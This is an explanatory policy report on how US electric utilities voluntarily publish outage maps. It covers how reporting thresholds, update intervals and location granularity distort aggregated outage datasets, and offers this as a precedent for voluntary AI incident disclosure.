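# Voluntary outage reporting by electric utilities as a precedent for voluntary AI incident disclosure

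## What do electric utilities publish about outages, and what are they required to publish?

The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, some of them private companies and others public bodies. Most keep a public online outage map showing where customers currently have no power. In most places, no rule sets which outages are small enough to leave off the map, how often the map must update, or how precisely it must locate each outage. Government agencies and private firms still copy data from these maps into national datasets, which emergency managers, journalists and researchers use as a record of how the grid has performed.

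Outside a narrow class of severe events, developers of artificial intelligence (AI), like utilities, mostly decide for themselves whether, when, and in how much detail to tell the public that one of their systems has caused harm. Outage maps are a useful precedent because utilities have had this freedom for more than a decade, and its effects on the data can be measured.

### From a failed line to the public map

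Suppose a branch falls on a neighbourhood line and cuts off 40 houses for 90 minutes. The utility learns of it through its outage management system, the software in which it records outages and plans repairs. NEI Electric Power Engineering's *December 2008 Ice Storm*, a report on a storm in New Hampshire, includes a diagram showing that such a system takes in customers' telephone calls, readings from remotely monitored grid equipment, signals from meters, and findings from line crews and inspectors in the field. The system then produces assignments for the crews and information for customers.

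The software used to rely almost entirely on telephone calls from customers. According to *General Overview of Smart Meters*, from NEMA, the trade association of electrical manufacturers, fewer than 20% of affected customers report an outage, because the rest are away from home or assume that a neighbour has already called. At that rate, the utility would hear from fewer than eight of the 40 houses. Smart meters report the outage automatically by sending a "last gasp" message as they lose power. The software then traces the messages and calls through a model of the network. If they all come from houses behind one fuse, the fault is probably there, and every other house behind that fuse is probably dark too. The initial customer count is therefore a prediction, which the crew later confirms or corrects.

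A utility that improves its outage detection will log more outages even if its grid stays the same, so it may look worse than a neighbouring utility that still waits for customers to call. T&D World's *Oncor Knows Outage Detection* describes how the Texas utility Oncor linked its meters to its outage management system and began to catch daytime failures that it would otherwise have missed until people came home and complained. These failures affected ten customers on average.

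In the last step, the outage appears on the utility's outage map. The map normally takes its figures automatically from the outage management system, and staff update it by hand when that system fails, according to *A dataset of recorded electricity outages by United States county 2014–2022* (Brelsford, Tennille and colleagues, 2024). If the utility's settings allow an outage of this size to appear, the map now shows 40 customers without power.

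Brelsford and colleagues note that utilities define "customer" differently, most typically as a meter, a building or a facility, so one customer may be a household or an entire business. This complicates calculating the percentage of an area without power. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (*Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, 2026) divided the number of customers without power in each county by the number of housing units there. In 293 counties, the result at some point exceeded 100%, mainly where commercial accounts and accounts with several meters are common.

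### Compulsory reports and annual averages

Besides the maps, there are two other streams of data, and both involve the federal government. A 1974 law requires utilities and grid operators to report large disturbances to the Department of Energy on form OE-417, now labeled DOE-417. The form, titled *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, lists 27 criteria. A utility that loses service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour or more has six hours to file. The deadline is one hour if a single incident causes an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for at least 15 minutes. Other criteria cover physical attacks, cyber incidents and fuel shortages, and some of these must be reported even if no customer loses power. A final report is due within 72 hours, and failure to comply can bring criminal fines and civil penalties.

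This is a duty to report to the government, not to publish. The U.S. Department of Energy may withhold the filing organisation's name and written account of the event where a freedom of information exemption applies. The department's *DOE417 Form Instructions* list the form's main purposes as emergency response, monthly federal statistics and, after severe or repeated problems, investigation.

The threshold of 50,000 customers is also far more than most utilities serve. Half serve fewer than 10,000, according to Brelsford and colleagues. A small utility would still have to report a complete shutdown of its local system, which is a separate criterion, but it probably would not have to report an ordinary storm that cuts power to half a town.

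The remaining stream of outage data consists of annual reliability averages. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the total time the average customer was without power in a year. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of interruptions the average customer experienced in the year. Both exclude momentary interruptions. To calculate SAIDI, a utility multiplies the number of customers in each outage by the outage's length, adds up the results and divides by the total number of customers it serves. A 90-minute outage at 40 houses contributes 40 × 90 = 3,600 customer-minutes. If the utility has 100,000 customers, its SAIDI rises by 0.036 minutes, or about two seconds.

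Americans went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, over an average of 1.5 interruptions, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). The agency, which is the Department of Energy's statistical arm, attributes nearly nine of those hours to major events, chiefly hurricanes. The average was almost 53 hours in South Carolina and under two in Arizona and Massachusetts. These averages allow broad comparisons between states and years, but they come out months later and cannot show which towns lost power on a given night.

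A 2011 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study found that only 35 states required utilities to report data on outages in local distribution networks, where most outages occur, and judged comprehensive comparisons across places or years impossible, according to Scientific American's *(A Lack of Good) Electricity Outage Data*. Federal tables are fuller now, covering 96% of New England's customers for 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*. They put Connecticut's coverage at 101.2%, which shows that official customer totals are not quite consistent.

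| Stream | What leads to an entry | Who gets it, and when | The 40-house outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage map | Any outage the utility's settings let through | The public, while the outage lasts | 40 customers, if the map shows outages that small |
| Form OE-417 | More than 50,000 customers out for an hour, 300 megawatts lost for 15 minutes, or another listed emergency | The Department of Energy, within one or six hours for most large outages | No entry |
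| SAIDI and SAIFI | Every interruption longer than a momentary one | The Energy Information Administration and then the public, after the year ends | About two seconds of SAIDI |

### How hundreds of pages become one dataset

Of these sources, only the outage maps can be used to follow a storm across a region hour by hour. But the maps show only current outages, so there is no record of past ones unless someone keeps saving copies.

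The federal government lacked such a collection in August 2003, when power lines sagged into trees and the resulting faults cascaded into the largest blackout in North American history. Over 50 million people lost power, and estimating that number took several hours. Brelsford and colleagues trace to this event the Department of Energy's decision to build what became EAGLE-I, the Environment for Analysis of Geo-Located Energy Information, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory now runs. In a 2014 account, the department instead emphasizes hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. Before EAGLE-I, according to the same account, a small team logged on to utility websites or contacted the companies by telephone and email, which could take hours.

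EAGLE-I automates that routine with programs called parsers, which read the number of customers without power from each utility's page every 15 minutes and assign those customers to counties. Because no rule prescribes a format for the pages, the Oak Ridge team has written dozens of types of parser. In January 2023, one type, for pages in the common data format JSON, served 125 utilities, while 60 other utilities needed custom code.

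Most of the team's work is maintaining the parsers. A utility may move its map to a new address and leave the old page online with outdated numbers, so the team watches for utilities whose counts have not changed in four days. It reads error reports daily, releases fixes twice a week and spends about two months each year checking every utility before the hurricane season. Staff also correct figures when emergency responders tell them a page is wrong, but the published files do not mark these corrections.

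Many pages give the number of customers without power but not the number served, so the team has to estimate the denominator as well. It takes a utility's total customers *C*, the population *P* of its service area and the population *p* of the part that lies in a given county, and computes that county's customers as

*c* = *p* × *C* / *P*.

If a utility has 100,000 customers in a service area of 250,000 people, the formula gives an estimate of 20,000 customers in a county where 50,000 of those people live. The formula assumes the same ratio of customers to people throughout the service area. This assumption will be least accurate where shops and factories cluster.

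The 40 houses end up as part of a county total in about six successive readings. *EAGLE-I Power Outage Data 2025* (Tansakul, Myers and colleagues, 2026), released in February 2026, still lists only the county, state, time and number of customers without power. It doesn't include the cause or street, or identify which readings belong to the same outage.

The Department put EAGLE-I's coverage at 75% of US electricity customers in 2014. The system collected outage data from 339 utilities with 137 million customers (86% of the total) in 2018, and from 456 utilities with 146 million customers (92%) by 2022. Myers (2023) gave a figure of 93% in *EAGLE-I*, a presentation to state energy officials. Most of the missing utilities are small, rural or municipal and lack the technology to publish live data that the parsers can read.

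These percentages include every customer whose utility is on the list, even if no data arrived from that utility. Golkar and colleagues found that the median county reported on only 9.3% of days in 2014. In 2020, the set of reporting counties first reached 97% overlap with the 2024 set, but it stayed at that level only from 2023. Partly for this reason, they began their study in 2022. A rise in recorded outages in the early years may reflect better data collection rather than a worsening grid.

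PowerOutage.us is the private counterpart of EAGLE-I. Jason Robinson, a database administrator, started it in 2016 because he liked watching outage maps during storms and was tired of opening a dozen of them. By 2018 he was collecting data from 571 utilities in his spare time and fixing errors as basic as misspelled county names, according to ENR's *'Spare Time' Project Yields Carolinas Power Outage Tracking Map*. The site's program checks most utility sites about every ten minutes. The main map is free, and the business makes its money by selling detailed and historical data to companies, agencies and news organisations.

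According to CNN's *When severe weather hits, the public turns to this site*, the site tracked about 943 utilities in 2025 and covered, by Robinson's estimate, 94% or 95% of customers. Some utilities, including two large ones in Arizona, did not provide data. The company now says it covers 96% of customers. That is only a few percentage points more than EAGLE-I covers, even though the site tracks roughly twice as many utilities. This is partly because the additional utilities tend to be small and partly because EAGLE-I can count a joint map, such as the one that 39 Iowa utilities share, as a single source.

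Where a utility does not state how many customers it has in an area, PowerOutage.us uses a cruder estimate, the largest outage it has ever recorded there, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. If the whole area has never lost power at once, this estimate will be too low, and the site will overstate the share of customers without power in the next bad storm.

Both services can repair a broken link or a misspelled name, but they can't recover an outage that the utility did not post. The company concedes that its data "will only be as accurate as the Utility reports it". This matters because the uses of EAGLE-I that Myers lists include supporting state applications for presidential disaster declarations and the case for replacing food benefits after an outage.

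### How far the maps are unregulated

Utilities must report large disturbances on form OE-417, whatever their outage maps show. Many states also collect reliability statistics, and some regulators, including the one in Texas, now require utilities to have a map. For most maps, utilities still largely control the settings that shape the data, including the smallest outage displayed, the time between updates, and the precision of the location. A federal project, the Outage Data Initiative Nationwide, encourages utilities to adopt a common format, but doing so is voluntary.

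Utilities can hold better data than their public outage maps show. *Extracting resilience events from utility outage data* (2025) uses records from every investor-owned utility in Massachusetts for 2013 to 2023, with the exact start and end of each outage, its location and the number of customers affected. The paper also uses EAGLE-I's county counts, which lack that detail. Where both kinds of record exist, researchers can compare what a utility knew with what outsiders could reconstruct from its public page.

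AI companies usually keep the fuller record of incidents, if one exists, to themselves. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, and some definitions also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. State law has begun to require the largest developers to report a narrow class of severe incidents to government, much as utilities must report severe blackouts on form OE-417. A voluntary public record of other incidents would be more like a utility's outage map, because each developer would choose which incidents to include, how soon to post them and how much detail to give.

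## How large must an outage be to appear, and what does the cut-off do to the counts?

The 40 houses without power appear on a public map only if the outage meets the utility's reporting threshold, the smallest event it publishes. Most utilities choose their own threshold, and even the Texas regulators, who require a map, declined to set a minimum.

A utility can change its threshold drastically. Rocky Mountain Power (2017), which serves more than a million customers in Utah, Wyoming and Idaho, announced a new map in June of that year. Its old page had highlighted only outages affecting more than 500 customers, while the new map put a red dot on every outage, down to a single customer. The outage at the 40 houses would have appeared only on the new map, even though neither the law nor the grid had changed.

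### Published minimums and the reasons for them

Other utilities have chosen numbers in between. Two Arizona utilities, Tucson Electric Power (TEP) and UniSource, leave out outages of fewer than 25 customers, according to TEP's *Outage map guide* and UniSource's *Outage FAQs*. Idaho Power's *Outage Center* shows outages of at least 10 customers, while Benton REA, a rural cooperative, shows outages of more than 10 members.

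Some utilities set the threshold by the type of failure instead of a number. Cleveland Public Power's *Outage Map* marks only the failure of whole feeders, the lines that carry power out from a substation, and omits "small isolated outages". One of Idaho Power's feeders may serve up to 2,000 customers. In 2024, Hawaiian Electric's *Customer Service* page warned that some "pocket outages" on Maui would not appear because the county had no outage management system.

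The map that 39 Iowa utilities share has the loosest rule. According to the Iowa Association of Electric Cooperatives' *Legal Disclaimer*, the map is mainly for outages serious enough for the cooperatives to report to the state, and smaller ones "will not always be reflected". The Iowa Administrative Code's *Notification of outages* (2025) sets that level very high. An outage can qualify if nearly an entire municipality loses power for more than six hours, and a utility may treat 75% of the customers there as meeting that condition. EAGLE-I takes its data for all 39 utilities from this map, so the same rule applies to that data.

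TEP and UniSource explain their minimum by "safety and privacy reasons". Neither elaborates, but presumably the worry is that a mark over a single house would let strangers know that its lights and perhaps its alarm are off. This justifies blurring the location more than it justifies omitting the outage. Rocky Mountain Power gives only an approximate location for each dot. Its sister company Pacific Power also generalises locations, but publishes the total number of outages and of customers affected. Evergy places the symbol near the electrical equipment where the outage began instead of over the home, according to its *Outage Map FAQs*. For more privacy, a utility could include small outages in a county total without drawing dots for them.

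Avoiding clutter is also a weak reason for a high threshold, since a map can merge symbols without deleting outages. *Map Help*, a 2016 user guide to one outage map, describes how nearby outages collapse into clusters when the user zooms out. A high threshold probably also increases telephone calls. Idaho Power asks customers to call if their outage is not on the map after 10 minutes, whereas the Columbus Division of Power tells customers on its *Power Outage Map* page that they need not call if they are inside a known outage area.

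The threshold can also differ between one utility's channels. TEP notes that its map covers more outages than its Facebook and Twitter feeds, which focus on longer and more widespread ones. A dataset built from the feeds would therefore count fewer outages than one built from the map.

### What a threshold does to the numbers

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a utility has 1,000 outages in a year: 800 of 10 customers each, 150 of 100, 45 of 1,000 and five of 20,000. The number of customer interruptions, which counts a customer once for every outage that customer experiences, is

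800 × 10 + 150 × 100 + 45 × 1,000 + 5 × 20,000 = 168,000.

Here is what the public would see of that year under three of the rules above.

| Rule | Outages shown | Customer interruptions shown | Average outage size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show every outage (Rocky Mountain Power since 2017) | 1,000 | 168,000 | 168 |
| Leave out fewer than 25 customers (TEP) | 200 (20%) | 160,000 (95%) | 800 |
| Show only more than 500 customers (Rocky Mountain Power's old page) | 50 (5%) | 145,000 (86%) | 2,900 |

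The old Rocky Mountain Power rule removes 95% of the outages but only 14% of the customer interruptions, because the five largest outages account for 60% of the interruptions. Dividing the remaining interruptions by the remaining outages gives an average outage size that is 17 times too high. A reader of this record could fairly estimate how many times customers lost power, but would greatly underestimate how often something broke and overestimate the size of a typical failure.

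Small outages make up an even larger share of real outages. For *Exploratory analysis of high-resolution power interruption data reveals spatial and temporal heterogeneity*, Dunn, Sohn and colleagues (2019) saved the public outage page of a utility in the western United States with nearly 5 million customers, about every nine minutes for three years from June 2014. They found that 70% of interruptions affected a single customer and 80% affected no more than 10. Benton's threshold of 10 would have hidden that 80% but barely changed the total number of customer interruptions. In 100 typical interruptions from the record, the 80 smallest add up to at most 170 customer interruptions (70 × 1 + 10 × 10), fewer than a single outage of a few hundred customers would cause.

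A threshold high enough to capture only the worst storms, however, would have missed most of the utility's customer interruptions and more than half of the time its customers spent without power. Dunn and colleagues found 14 periods in which more than 50,000 customers were without power at once, the size at which form OE-417 comes into play. These periods contained 8% of all interruptions, 13% of customer interruptions and 40% of the time customers spent without power. The share of time is higher because outages in big storms last longer. In the invented example, by contrast, a handful of huge outages dominates the total.

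### When the total fails as well

A utility normally applies its threshold to each outage, not to the storm that caused it. In Dunn and colleagues' data, no single interruption reached 50,000 customers, but smaller ones during storms added up to as many as 168,000 customers without power at once across the territory. If a storm broke 2,000 neighbourhood lines and cut off 30 customers on each, 60,000 customers would lose power, and Rocky Mountain Power's old page would have shown none of them.

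Small outages may also last longer. UniSource says that it usually handles emergencies and the transmission system first, then critical services and main corridors, and finally smaller neighbourhoods. Suppose that the 800 small outages in the invented example last 24 hours each and the other 200 last one hour. The small ones then account for 192,000 of 352,000 customer-hours, and a threshold of 500 captures only 41% of the total instead of 86%. If a map applies its threshold to the current count, an outage can also disappear before the repair is finished. An outage of 600 customers would drop off the map once crews had reconnected the first 100.

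Harm also depends on who loses power, not only on how many customers do. McBrien, Mork and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing bias in measuring power outage exposure with simulations* that losing power can be life-threatening for people who use ventilators or oxygen equipment at home. UniSource runs an alert programme for customers who depend on such devices, but an outage confined to one of their homes would fall below its map's minimum of 25 customers. If outages like this cause most of the harm, the larger outages on the map reveal little about it. A severity threshold for AI incidents would carry the same risk of missing most of the harm.

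One remedy is to include some outages because of their consequences, whatever their size. Iowa's notification rule for cooperatives and municipal utilities, in the Iowa Administrative Code (2025), covers any outage that the utility considers significant, including a loss of more than six hours to an important public health or safety facility. An outage that long at a hospital would qualify even though the hospital may count as only one customer, while one at a patient's home would qualify only if the utility considered it significant.

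Thresholds can also mislead people about causes. At the utility Dunn and colleagues studied, most interruptions began in the morning, possibly because crews do planned maintenance then. An earlier national study of emergency reports to the Department of Energy found that most large incidents began in the afternoon. Part of the difference may come from comparing one western utility with the whole country. But planned maintenance rarely blacks out 50,000 customers, so a record limited to outages at least that large would leave out almost all such work, and anyone using the record to decide what to fix would see mostly severe weather and cascading failures.

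### Two false conclusions

When a utility lowers its reporting threshold, its grid appears to get worse. Suppose the invented utility used the 500-customer rule last year and publishes every outage this year, while its grid performs identically. Its published outages rise from 50 to 1,000, and its average outage shrinks from 2,900 customers to 168. A reader who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the grid has become much better at containing faults. Customer interruptions change the least of the three figures, but they still rise by 16%.

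Rocky Mountain Power's change in 2017 could have left a break like this in any dataset built from its page. Brelsford and colleagues warn that differences in how utilities report carry over into EAGLE-I and make it inconsistent over time. With a list of individual outages, an analyst could make the two periods comparable by leaving out any outage after the change that affected 500 customers or fewer. EAGLE-I's public files don't allow this because they combine outages into county totals.

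Researchers often want their own threshold. Golkar and colleagues counted an outage event only when the number of customers without power stayed at or above 5% of a county's housing units for a minimum time, with short dips allowed. At lower thresholds, small background outages dominated the events they detected. Their choice is harmless because other researchers can go back to the same data and try 2% or 10%. A utility's threshold can do harm because it leaves smaller outages out of the record, so users can raise the threshold but not lower it.

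The utility with the fewest published outages also does not necessarily have the best grid. If three utilities each had the outages in the invented year, they would publish 1,000, 200 and 50 of them under the three rules in the table, and the one that disclosed the most would seem to have the worst grid. The Iowa Association of Electric Cooperatives warns readers not to compare utilities on its joint map, partly because members with automated reporting may show more outages.

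PowerOutage.us ranks utilities even though their public maps have different cut-offs. In one snapshot, its *Rocky Mountain Power* page listed 292 of 1.3 million customers without power and ranked the utility 70th in the country for total outages. Its *Idaho Power Company* page listed 16 of 516,000 and ranked that utility 171st. Rocky Mountain Power is larger and may have had worse weather. But unless the site gets a fuller feed than the one behind Idaho Power's public map, its Idaho figure omits every outage affecting one to nine customers, while its Rocky Mountain Power figure includes them. Any such distortion is greatest on quiet days like this one, when no large outage dominates the total.

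Even an official list can mix thresholds. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *customer outage history* includes storms that cut off more than 20,000 customers of Consumers Energy or DTE Electric, or more than 5% of the customers of any other utility the commission regulates. A company with 10,000 customers would get an entry for a storm that cut off just over 500. These thresholds are sensible for finding storms that were serious for each company, but they make the number of entries useless for comparing companies.

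### Minimum durations

A threshold can also be a length of time. Under the industry's usual standard, IEEE 1366, an interruption of five minutes or less generally counts as momentary and is excluded from SAIDI and SAIFI. This has a similar effect to a minimum size. In Dunn and colleagues' data, 10% of interruptions lasted less than 10 minutes, and the mean was 180 minutes. Excluding those short interruptions would remove less than 1% of the total duration but raise the mean to about 200 minutes. Because the readings were nine minutes apart, the data probably omit many of the shortest interruptions, so a 10-minute cut-off would exclude more than 10% of actual interruptions.

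Leaving short interruptions out of the record also removes some early warnings of longer outages. UniSource explains that a line may go dead and come back within 15 seconds when lightning strikes nearby or a branch brushes against it, and that repeated cases can mean equipment needs repair.

Minimum durations can be much longer than five minutes. In October 2011, the Iowa Utilities Board (2011) raised the minimum in its notification rule from two hours to six, so a four-hour blackout of an entire town no longer met the threshold. The number of notifications could therefore have fallen without any improvement in reliability.

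For some purposes, though, leaving out short outages makes the answer more accurate. McBrien and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a year of outages and hospital admissions in 100 counties. They raised admissions by a known amount on days with a long enough outage, then estimated that increase by counting only outages of eight hours or more. When only outages of 12 hours or more did harm, the estimate was on average 65% too low, because harmless outages diluted the harmful ones. When outages of four hours or more did harm, it was only 7% too low, because the missed outages fell among the many ordinary days used for comparison, where they made little difference.

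A researcher who wants to know how dangerous a long outage is may do better with a high minimum duration than a low one. But a high minimum would undercount the people harmed, because it would leave out everyone admitted to hospital after an outage of four to eight hours. The right minimum depends on the question and the illness, and McBrien and colleagues recommend trying several, which is possible only if the data include short outages.

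## How often is the record refreshed, and which outages fall between updates?

Even if a utility sets no minimum duration for the outages it reports, its map can miss outages that start and end within one update interval, the time between two refreshes. If a branch cuts off power to 40 houses at 9:01 and the power returns at 9:11, a map that refreshes at 9:00 and 9:15 never shows the outage.

### The intervals utilities state

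These utilities' stated update intervals range from five to 30 minutes. CenterPoint Energy, whose territory includes Houston, loads new data every five minutes, according to its *Outage Tracker* page. Evergy updates its map every 10 minutes. Austin Energy, the city's utility, gives the same interval in *Using the Outage Map*, as does the City of Midland's *Power Outage* page for Oncor. Pacific Power "typically" takes 15 minutes and shows the time of the latest update below the map. Orange and Rockland, a utility in New York and New Jersey, gives a range of 15 to 30 minutes in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. CenterPoint, Evergy, Pacific Power and Orange and Rockland still gave these figures in 2026.

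The update interval can differ within one company. In 2024, Hawaiian Electric's *Customer Service* page gave 15 minutes for Oahu and 30 for Maui County and Hawaii Island. *Hawaii Island Power Outage Map Introduced* (Big Island Video News, 2021) had already reported the 30-minute interval. That figure may be out of date, because the company changed its outage reporting system on those islands in May 2025 (*New toll-free numbers to report outages on Hawaii Island and Maui County*, 2025). In 2026, its *Maui County Outage Map* page gave no interval and warned only that updates may lag when there are several outages. Orange and Rockland and Austin Energy also warn of slower updates in bad weather.

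A refresh does not always add new information. CenterPoint notes an outage's status changes only when the company has learned something new. Austin Energy says an outage may take up to 20 minutes to appear after a customer reports it, although the map updates every 10 minutes.

In 2025, Texas-New Mexico Power (TNMP) told customers that an outage would appear on its map within about 20 minutes of a report and drop off within about 20 minutes of repair. It stated these delays instead of an update interval. When it announced a redesigned map, TNMP promised "real-time" information without giving a figure. If the delays in adding and removing an outage are equal, the map shows the correct length for the outage but the wrong start and end times. If the delay in removing it is longer, the outage looks longer than it was. Unitil's *How current is the information on the outage map?* describes such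 a case, in which the map is normally a few minutes behind but an outage sometimes stays on it until crews confirm that their work is complete.

Austin Energy says its map can drop an outage once crews repair a transformer, even if a fallen tree is still cutting off power to a few houses. The utility may not know about those houses until someone there reports the outage again. A dataset built from the map would then record one long outage for these customers as two shorter ones.

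Even the Texas rule that requires an outage map sets no update interval. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting Amendments to §25.52* (2025) requires the map to show when it was last updated. Commenting on the draft, the Alliance for Retail Markets asked for accuracy standards that would include how long a reported outage takes to appear on the map. The commission replied that such standards were premature.

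### The chance of catching a short outage

Building a dataset from the maps adds a second layer of sampling. Brelsford and colleagues say EAGLE-I collects data every 15 minutes to balance freshness against the computing required. A short outage enters the dataset only if it is on the map when the collector checks.

Take the simpler case in which the map is always up to date and the collector visits every *T* minutes. An outage lasting *d* minutes may begin at any point between two visits. If *d* is less than *T*, the collector sees the outage only if it begins in the last *d* minutes before a visit. So the probability of seeing it is

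*d* / *T* when *d* is less than *T*, and 1 otherwise.

Brelsford and colleagues give EAGLE-I a 2/3 chance of recording a 10-minute outage and a 1/3 chance of recording a 5-minute one. EAGLE-I therefore misses a third of 10-minute outages, which count towards SAIDI and SAIFI, unlike most 5-minute ones.

The rule relies on outages beginning at random times. Planned work that always starts on the hour breaks this assumption, because EAGLE-I's runs start on the hour too. Depending on the map's delay, the collector might record nearly all of the resulting outages or nearly none.

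When the map refreshes less often than the collector visits, the map's refresh interval replaces *T*. If a map refreshes every 30 minutes and a collector visits every 15 minutes, the collector copies each version twice, and its chance of recording a 10-minute outage falls to 1/3. At the intervals Hawaiian Electric gave in 2024, a 10-minute outage was therefore twice as likely to be recorded on Oahu as on Maui.

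When a map's refresh interval and a collector's visit interval don't line up, the collector can miss more outages than either interval alone would cause it to miss. Suppose a map refreshes every 10 minutes, as Evergy's does, and a collector visits every 15. Visits at 9:00, 9:15 and 9:30 pick up the versions from 9:00, 9:10 and 9:30. The collector never sees the 9:20 version, so it misses an outage that lasts from 9:12 to 9:27. A 15-minute outage has only a 5/6 chance of being recorded, even though neither interval is longer than 15 minutes.

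### What sampling does to counts, durations and totals

Suppose a utility has 900 outages, each affecting one customer. Of these, 300 last 5 minutes, 300 last 10 minutes and 300 last 30 minutes. The table shows what a dataset would contain on average if it counts each sighting as one full interval of outage.

| | True figures | Snapshot every 15 minutes | Snapshot every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
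| 5-minute outages | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| 10-minute outages | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 30-minute outages | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| All outages | 900 | 600 | 450 |
| Mean true duration of those included | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Mean duration as recorded | 15 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Customer-hours as recorded | 225 | 225 | 225 |

The mean duration is wrong for two reasons. Sampling is more likely to catch long outages, which raises the mean true duration of the recorded outages from 15 minutes to 19 or 23, depending on the interval. It also rounds short outages up, because a 5-minute outage that coincides with a snapshot is counted as lasting the full interval of 15 or 30 minutes. If the utility halved its interval from 30 minutes to 15, the number of published outages would rise by a third and their average duration would appear to fall, even if nothing on the grid had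 changed.

Sampling misses some short outages and overstates the length of others, but these errors cancel on average in the total customer-hours. With a snapshot every 15 minutes, a 5-minute outage has a two-in-three chance of being missed and a one-in-three chance of being recorded as 15 minutes, so its average recorded length is 5 minutes. The same holds for outages of any length. If snapshots are *T* minutes apart, an outage of *d* minutes coincides with *d*/*T* snapshots on average, and each one adds *T* minutes. A researcher can therefore use sampled data to estimate how much electricity service a region lost, although the same data would give a misleading count of outages.

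The dataset's estimates of customer-hours lost are accurate only on average. If 3,000 customers lose power for five minutes, the true loss is 250 customer-hours, but the dataset will show either 750 or zero. Such errors mostly even out over a year across a whole state, but they may not for one town on one day.

It also depends on how the researcher measures duration. Dunn and colleagues measured from the first reading that showed an outage to the first that no longer did, which counts each sighting as a full interval. *Deep Learning-Based Weather-Related Power Outage Prediction with Socio-Economic and Power Infrastructure Data* (2024), a study of the Michigan utility DTE, also used copies made every 15 minutes but took the last sighting as the end, so an outage seen only once has a duration of zero. For the 900 invented outages, this method would record 15 minutes for each 30-minute outage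 and zero for the rest, a total of 75 customer-hours instead of 225. The DTE study worked with hourly figures, so the loss probably mattered less there than it would in a study of repair times.

Dunn and colleagues thought they had missed few changes, because the number of customers without power at a given location changed only once every 170 minutes on average, while their program checked about every nine minutes. That average is good evidence about the outages they saw, but it can't show how many others began and ended between two checks, since those left no readings to include. The team did caution that its figures for interruptions of less than 30 minutes might be an artefact of the sampling.

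The update interval hardly matters for large storms. Dunn and colleagues compared their peak counts with the Department of Energy's emergency reports. The totals for the ten incidents with figures in both sources differ by less than 1%, although for one incident in 2017 the map showed 130,000 customers and the department reported 100,000. Golkar and colleagues could keep only the highest EAGLE-I reading in each six-hour window because the median outage event in their study lasted 30 hours at most of the thresholds they tried.

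### A live map is not an archive

These losses occur because a live map shows only the outages in progress when it is refreshed. The only public record of earlier outages is whatever someone copied before the map changed. A list of every outage since the last refresh could be published once a day without missing any, just as a quarterly list of AI incidents could be late but still complete.

In October 2019, the Californian utility PG&E cut off power to several million people as a precaution against wildfires. *Tracking PG&E outages by scraping to a git repo* (Willison, 2019) describes how a programmer had already been copying the utility's outage data every 10 minutes for more than four months. He saved the copies in a version-control system, which keeps every earlier state of a file, so the saved versions formed a history of the data. Open Kentuckiana (2019), a volunteer group, used the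 same method for the Kentucky utilities LG&E and KU and turned the saved versions into a searchable database every six hours.

Such histories last only as long as someone maintains them. Willison's *pge-outages* says his current record of PG&E's map starts on 4 February 2024. Unless someone else copied the page between his earlier run and this one, the gap can't be filled from the map. PowerOutage.us sells its archive, but when the blogger srcramer asked about buying the outlines of individual outages, the company could offer nothing finer than city and county data, according to *Power Outages in SF Bay Area (Part 1)*.

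A live map also keeps no record of corrections. Suppose the outage management system predicts that 60 customers have lost power, and a crew then finds that only 40 have. The map replaces 60 with 40. A collector may have both numbers, but not the reason for the change. Dunn and colleagues treated every fall in the count as a partial restoration and every rise as more customers losing power. Their method would count this correction as 60 interruptions, 20 of them quickly repaired, even though those 20 customers never lost power.

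Adhikari, Wertz and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying Power Systems Resilience Using Statistical Analysis and Bayesian Learning* that EAGLE-I's county totals do not show whether repeated counts are of the same customers, so 40 without power in three successive readings may be the same 40 customers or three different groups. The method in *Extracting resilience events from utility outage data* treats each rise in a county's count as an apparent outage, so it misses an outage that replaces another of the same size between readings. It also ignores counts of 30 or fewer in Massachusetts, partly because the recorded number sometimes stays at a small value after an outage ends.

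Some privileged EAGLE-I users, such as regional coordinators at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, can also overwrite a utility's figures based on local knowledge. When the Oak Ridge team finds an error during its annual check, it corrects the data only from then on, so the earlier figures stay wrong.

Texas requires the utilities it regulates to keep complete records of all but momentary interruptions for five years, including the time, duration, cause and number of customers affected. The commission's order does not require them to publish these records, but their outage maps must show when the utility received a report of each outage or otherwise identified it. Oncor asked the commission to drop the map requirement, arguing that an area may lose power several times in one storm and that the times could then confuse customers, but the commission refused. Someone collecting snapshots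 of a Texas map can therefore learn roughly when an outage began from a single snapshot, even one taken ten minutes later. They still have to guess when it ended, and they miss any outage that began and ended between snapshots. A daily list of restored outages with their start and end times would fill both gaps, and the utilities already have to keep the data for it.

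## How precisely are outages located, and what is lost when areas are merged?

An outage map could show the 40 houses as a dot on their street, as a shaded outline around several streets, or only as part of a county total. Each utility chooses the granularity of its map, meaning how finely it divides outages by place. Anyone who combines the maps into a national dataset has to convert locations from hundreds of utilities into one set of areas.

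### Counties, points, zip codes and polygons

EAGLE-I converts all the outage locations it collects to counties. Brelsford and colleagues counted how many of its utilities use each location format and scored each format for precision, with 100 as the best score.

| What the utility publishes | Utilities | How EAGLE-I assigns it to counties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| County totals | 210 | Uses them directly | 100 |
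| Points | 191 | Puts the whole outage in the county that contains the point | 75 |
| Zip code (postal area) totals | 36 | Splits them by area if the zip code crosses a county line | 50 |
| Irregular polygons (outlines drawn on the map) | 10 | Splits them by area if the outline crosses a county line | 25 |

An outage shown as a point may be located less precisely than it appears, because no standard defines what the point represents. It can be a substation, the centre of an affected area or a single meter without power. If it is the centre of an area that straddles a county line, EAGLE-I will assign some customers to the wrong county. Polygons range from one neighbourhood block to a utility's whole service territory. EAGLE-I uses a whole-territory polygon only if the territory lies entirely within one county.

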